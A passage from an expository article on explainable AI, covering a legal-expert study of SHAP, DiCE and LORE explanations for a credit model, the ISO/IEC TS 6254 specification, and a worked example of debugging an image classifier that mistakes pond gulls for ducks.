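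The experts played the role of internal consultant to a bank that used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict credit risk. State and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 German loan records from the 1970s, which they modernized by changing marks to euros and telephone ownership to electric car ownership. The model classified 81.5% of the test cases correctly.

Every expert saw a global SHAP chart of each feature's average importance. They also saw two of three local explanations: a SHAP chart for one applicant, two counterfactuals from DiCE, and a pair of rules from LORE, one for the actual decision and one for the opposite decision. The experts judged the explanations for two customers whom the model rated as high-risk, one correctly and one wrongly.

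After each explanation, they rated how well they understood the decision and described anything missing or misleading. They also rated their agreement with five statements:

- An average person could understand the explanation.
- It gives the reasons for the decision in enough detail.
- It enables the customer to contest the decision.
- It does not conflict with the bank's interests, such as intellectual property.
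- It lets the customer check whether the decision was lawful and fair under other laws.

None of the methods did well:

| Explanation | Experts who saw it | Clear to an average person? | Enough to contest? | Enough to check lawfulness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | mostly no | mostly no | mostly no |
| Local SHAP | 8 | divided | divided | clearly no |
| DiCE | 6 | mostly no | yes, by a small majority | mostly no |
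| LORE | 4 | divided | no or undecided | divided |

With so few people, the differences between the local methods mean little. The experts' dissatisfaction with global SHAP is more consistent, and they convincingly object that a chart of average importance contains nothing about the individual customer.

Some of the other complaints arose from the material itself. In one case, the rejected customer was unemployed, had no checking account and wanted to borrow €1,282. According to the first DiCE counterfactual, the model would have approved the loan if the customer had had an overdrawn checking account and at least three dependants. That counterfactual may be faithful to the model, but it is bad advice. One expert objected that a counterfactual does not match the intuitive idea of an explanation if people cannot act on it.

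The LORE rule for the same customer began with the condition that "checking_account" was at most 0.16, which seems to mean, after rescaling, that the customer had no checking account. Part of the criticism is therefore about presentation. A bank could keep the method and rewrite the rule in ordinary language, as several experts suggested.

The answers were similar whether or not the model was right about the customer. State and colleagues conclude that they cannot call any of the four explanations compliant with the GDPR. The experts cared most about whether an explanation helps people exercise their rights.

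Some of the experts raised concerns about conflicts of interest in the interviews, but the questionnaire responses contained none. The scenario made such concerns less likely because it assumed that the bank was truthful. State and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say they also asked some leading questions.

### What technical lists include and leave out

The experts' concerns overlap only partly with the property lists by Nauta, Subhash, Dembinsky and Fresz and their respective colleagues.

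| Concern in the study | Closest technical property |
|---|---|
| The explanation is hard to understand | covariate complexity, compactness |
| It lacks details about the customer's own case | completeness |
| It should combine text and graphics, perhaps in layers | composition |
| It should suit its audience | context |
| It should combine global and local information | coverage and consilience, in the extended list by Fresz and colleagues |
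| It should enable the customer to contest the decision | context in part, and counterability in the extended list |
| Outsiders could use it to copy the model | none, though Sokol and Flach's fact sheets cover this risk |
| It should justify the decision as lawful | none |
| It should be available in translation and to people with disabilities | none |
| Someone independent should oversee the bank's system | none |

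The last three concerns are not measurable features of an explanation method, so it is reasonable to leave them out when comparing SHAP with LIME, but they still matter when deciding what to send a customer.

None of the themes that State and colleagues derived from the interviews concerns whether an explanation is stable or faithful to the model. Lawyers looking at a single chart can't tell whether a second run would produce a different one, and the scenario had told them to trust the bank. Interviews with legal experts therefore can't replace technical tests.

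### An international specification without legal force

International standards bodies have tried to cover both sides. In the technical specification TS 6254, published in September 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) offer guidance on choosing explanation methods, including for organizations that have to comply with regulation. The document classifies four things:

- Objectives, by ten groups of stakeholders. These include developers, users, auditors, authorities and "AI subjects", the people whom a system affects.
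- The role of explainability at eight stages of a system's life, from inception to retirement.
- Properties, divided into what the audience needs, the form of the explanation, the technical approach, and technical constraints such as how much access a method requires.
- Methods, divided into empirical analysis, post-hoc methods, inherently interpretable components, methods that depend on a system's architecture or task, and explanations of data.

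Empirical analysis is an unusual category for a taxonomy of explanation methods. It covers techniques such as error analysis and ablation (removing part of a system to see what changes). The list of forms has the familiar flaw of overlapping categories. It puts "example-based" next to "visual" and "textual", but a photograph of a similar case is both example-based and visual.

TS 6254 is a technical specification, not a full international standard, and following either is voluntary. It also has no special effect under EU law, because the AI Act reserves its presumption of compliance for harmonized European standards, most of which have yet to appear. A bank can use TS 6254 to justify its choice of a method, but not as proof of compliance. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more transparency from the organizations developing the harmonized standards, according to the European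 Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### Looking for a bug in an image classifier

These schemes are easier to judge on a task for which no law requires an explanation. Suppose a photo app correctly identifies 900 of 1,000 pictures of gulls. Its developer sorts the pictures by background and finds that the app recognizes 880 of the 900 gulls in the air or on land, but only 20 of the 100 on ponds. It labels most of the other pond gulls as ducks, so she suspects that the classifier treats water as a sign of a duck.

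The typology by Tsakalakis and colleagues helps the developer a little. Its recipients include data engineers, and its goals include "scrutability" (flagging errors) and "behaviour modification", which together suggest a detailed explanation for internal use. Most of the remaining dimensions don't affect which method she should use. They classify the requirement as internal and recommended, and the explanation as given after the prediction and at her request. "Minimum content" should specify what the explanation must include, but the legal engineer would normally derive that from a rule or policy, and the developer has neither.

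Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues note that a data scientist debugging a loan model needs a fundamentally different explanation from a rejected applicant. In their first layer, however, they choose the method on legal grounds, so the developer has to substitute her own purpose for the law's. Fidelity matters to her, but accessibility and lawfulness don't. Homogeneity is useful in a way they did not intend, because she can check whether a surrogate is as faithful for pond pictures as for the rest. Accuracy would mislead her, because a surrogate that correctly recognized gulls on ponds would score well and hide the bug.

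Like the legal experts, she would benefit from having global and local information together, since she wants to understand individual errors and the pattern behind them. Their requests for plain language and translations are not relevant to her.

ISO/IEC TS 6254 fits the task best. It lists finding and fixing bugs as a goal for developers, and its empirical methods include "fine-grained evaluation", which she did when she sorted the pictures by background.

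Her next step requires technical distinctions that the two legal schemes lack. One is how much access she has to the model. She has the whole network, so she can use gradients and TCAV. Another is what a method explains. A saliency map can show whether the water influenced one prediction, and TCAV can test whether the concept "water" generally raises the score for "duck". Training-data attribution might lead her to the cause, for example that nearly all the pond pictures in the training data showed ducks. She could then add pictures of gulls on ponds and retrain the classifier.

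How a method works matters as well. If the classifier is certain that it sees a duck, a gradient-based saliency map could leave the pond dark, and the developer might wrongly rule out the water as the cause. Replacing the whole pond with grass and running the classifier again is a better test. In the typology by Tsakalakis and colleagues, both results would be local explanations for a data engineer with the goal of scrutability, so the typology gives the developer no reason to prefer either one.
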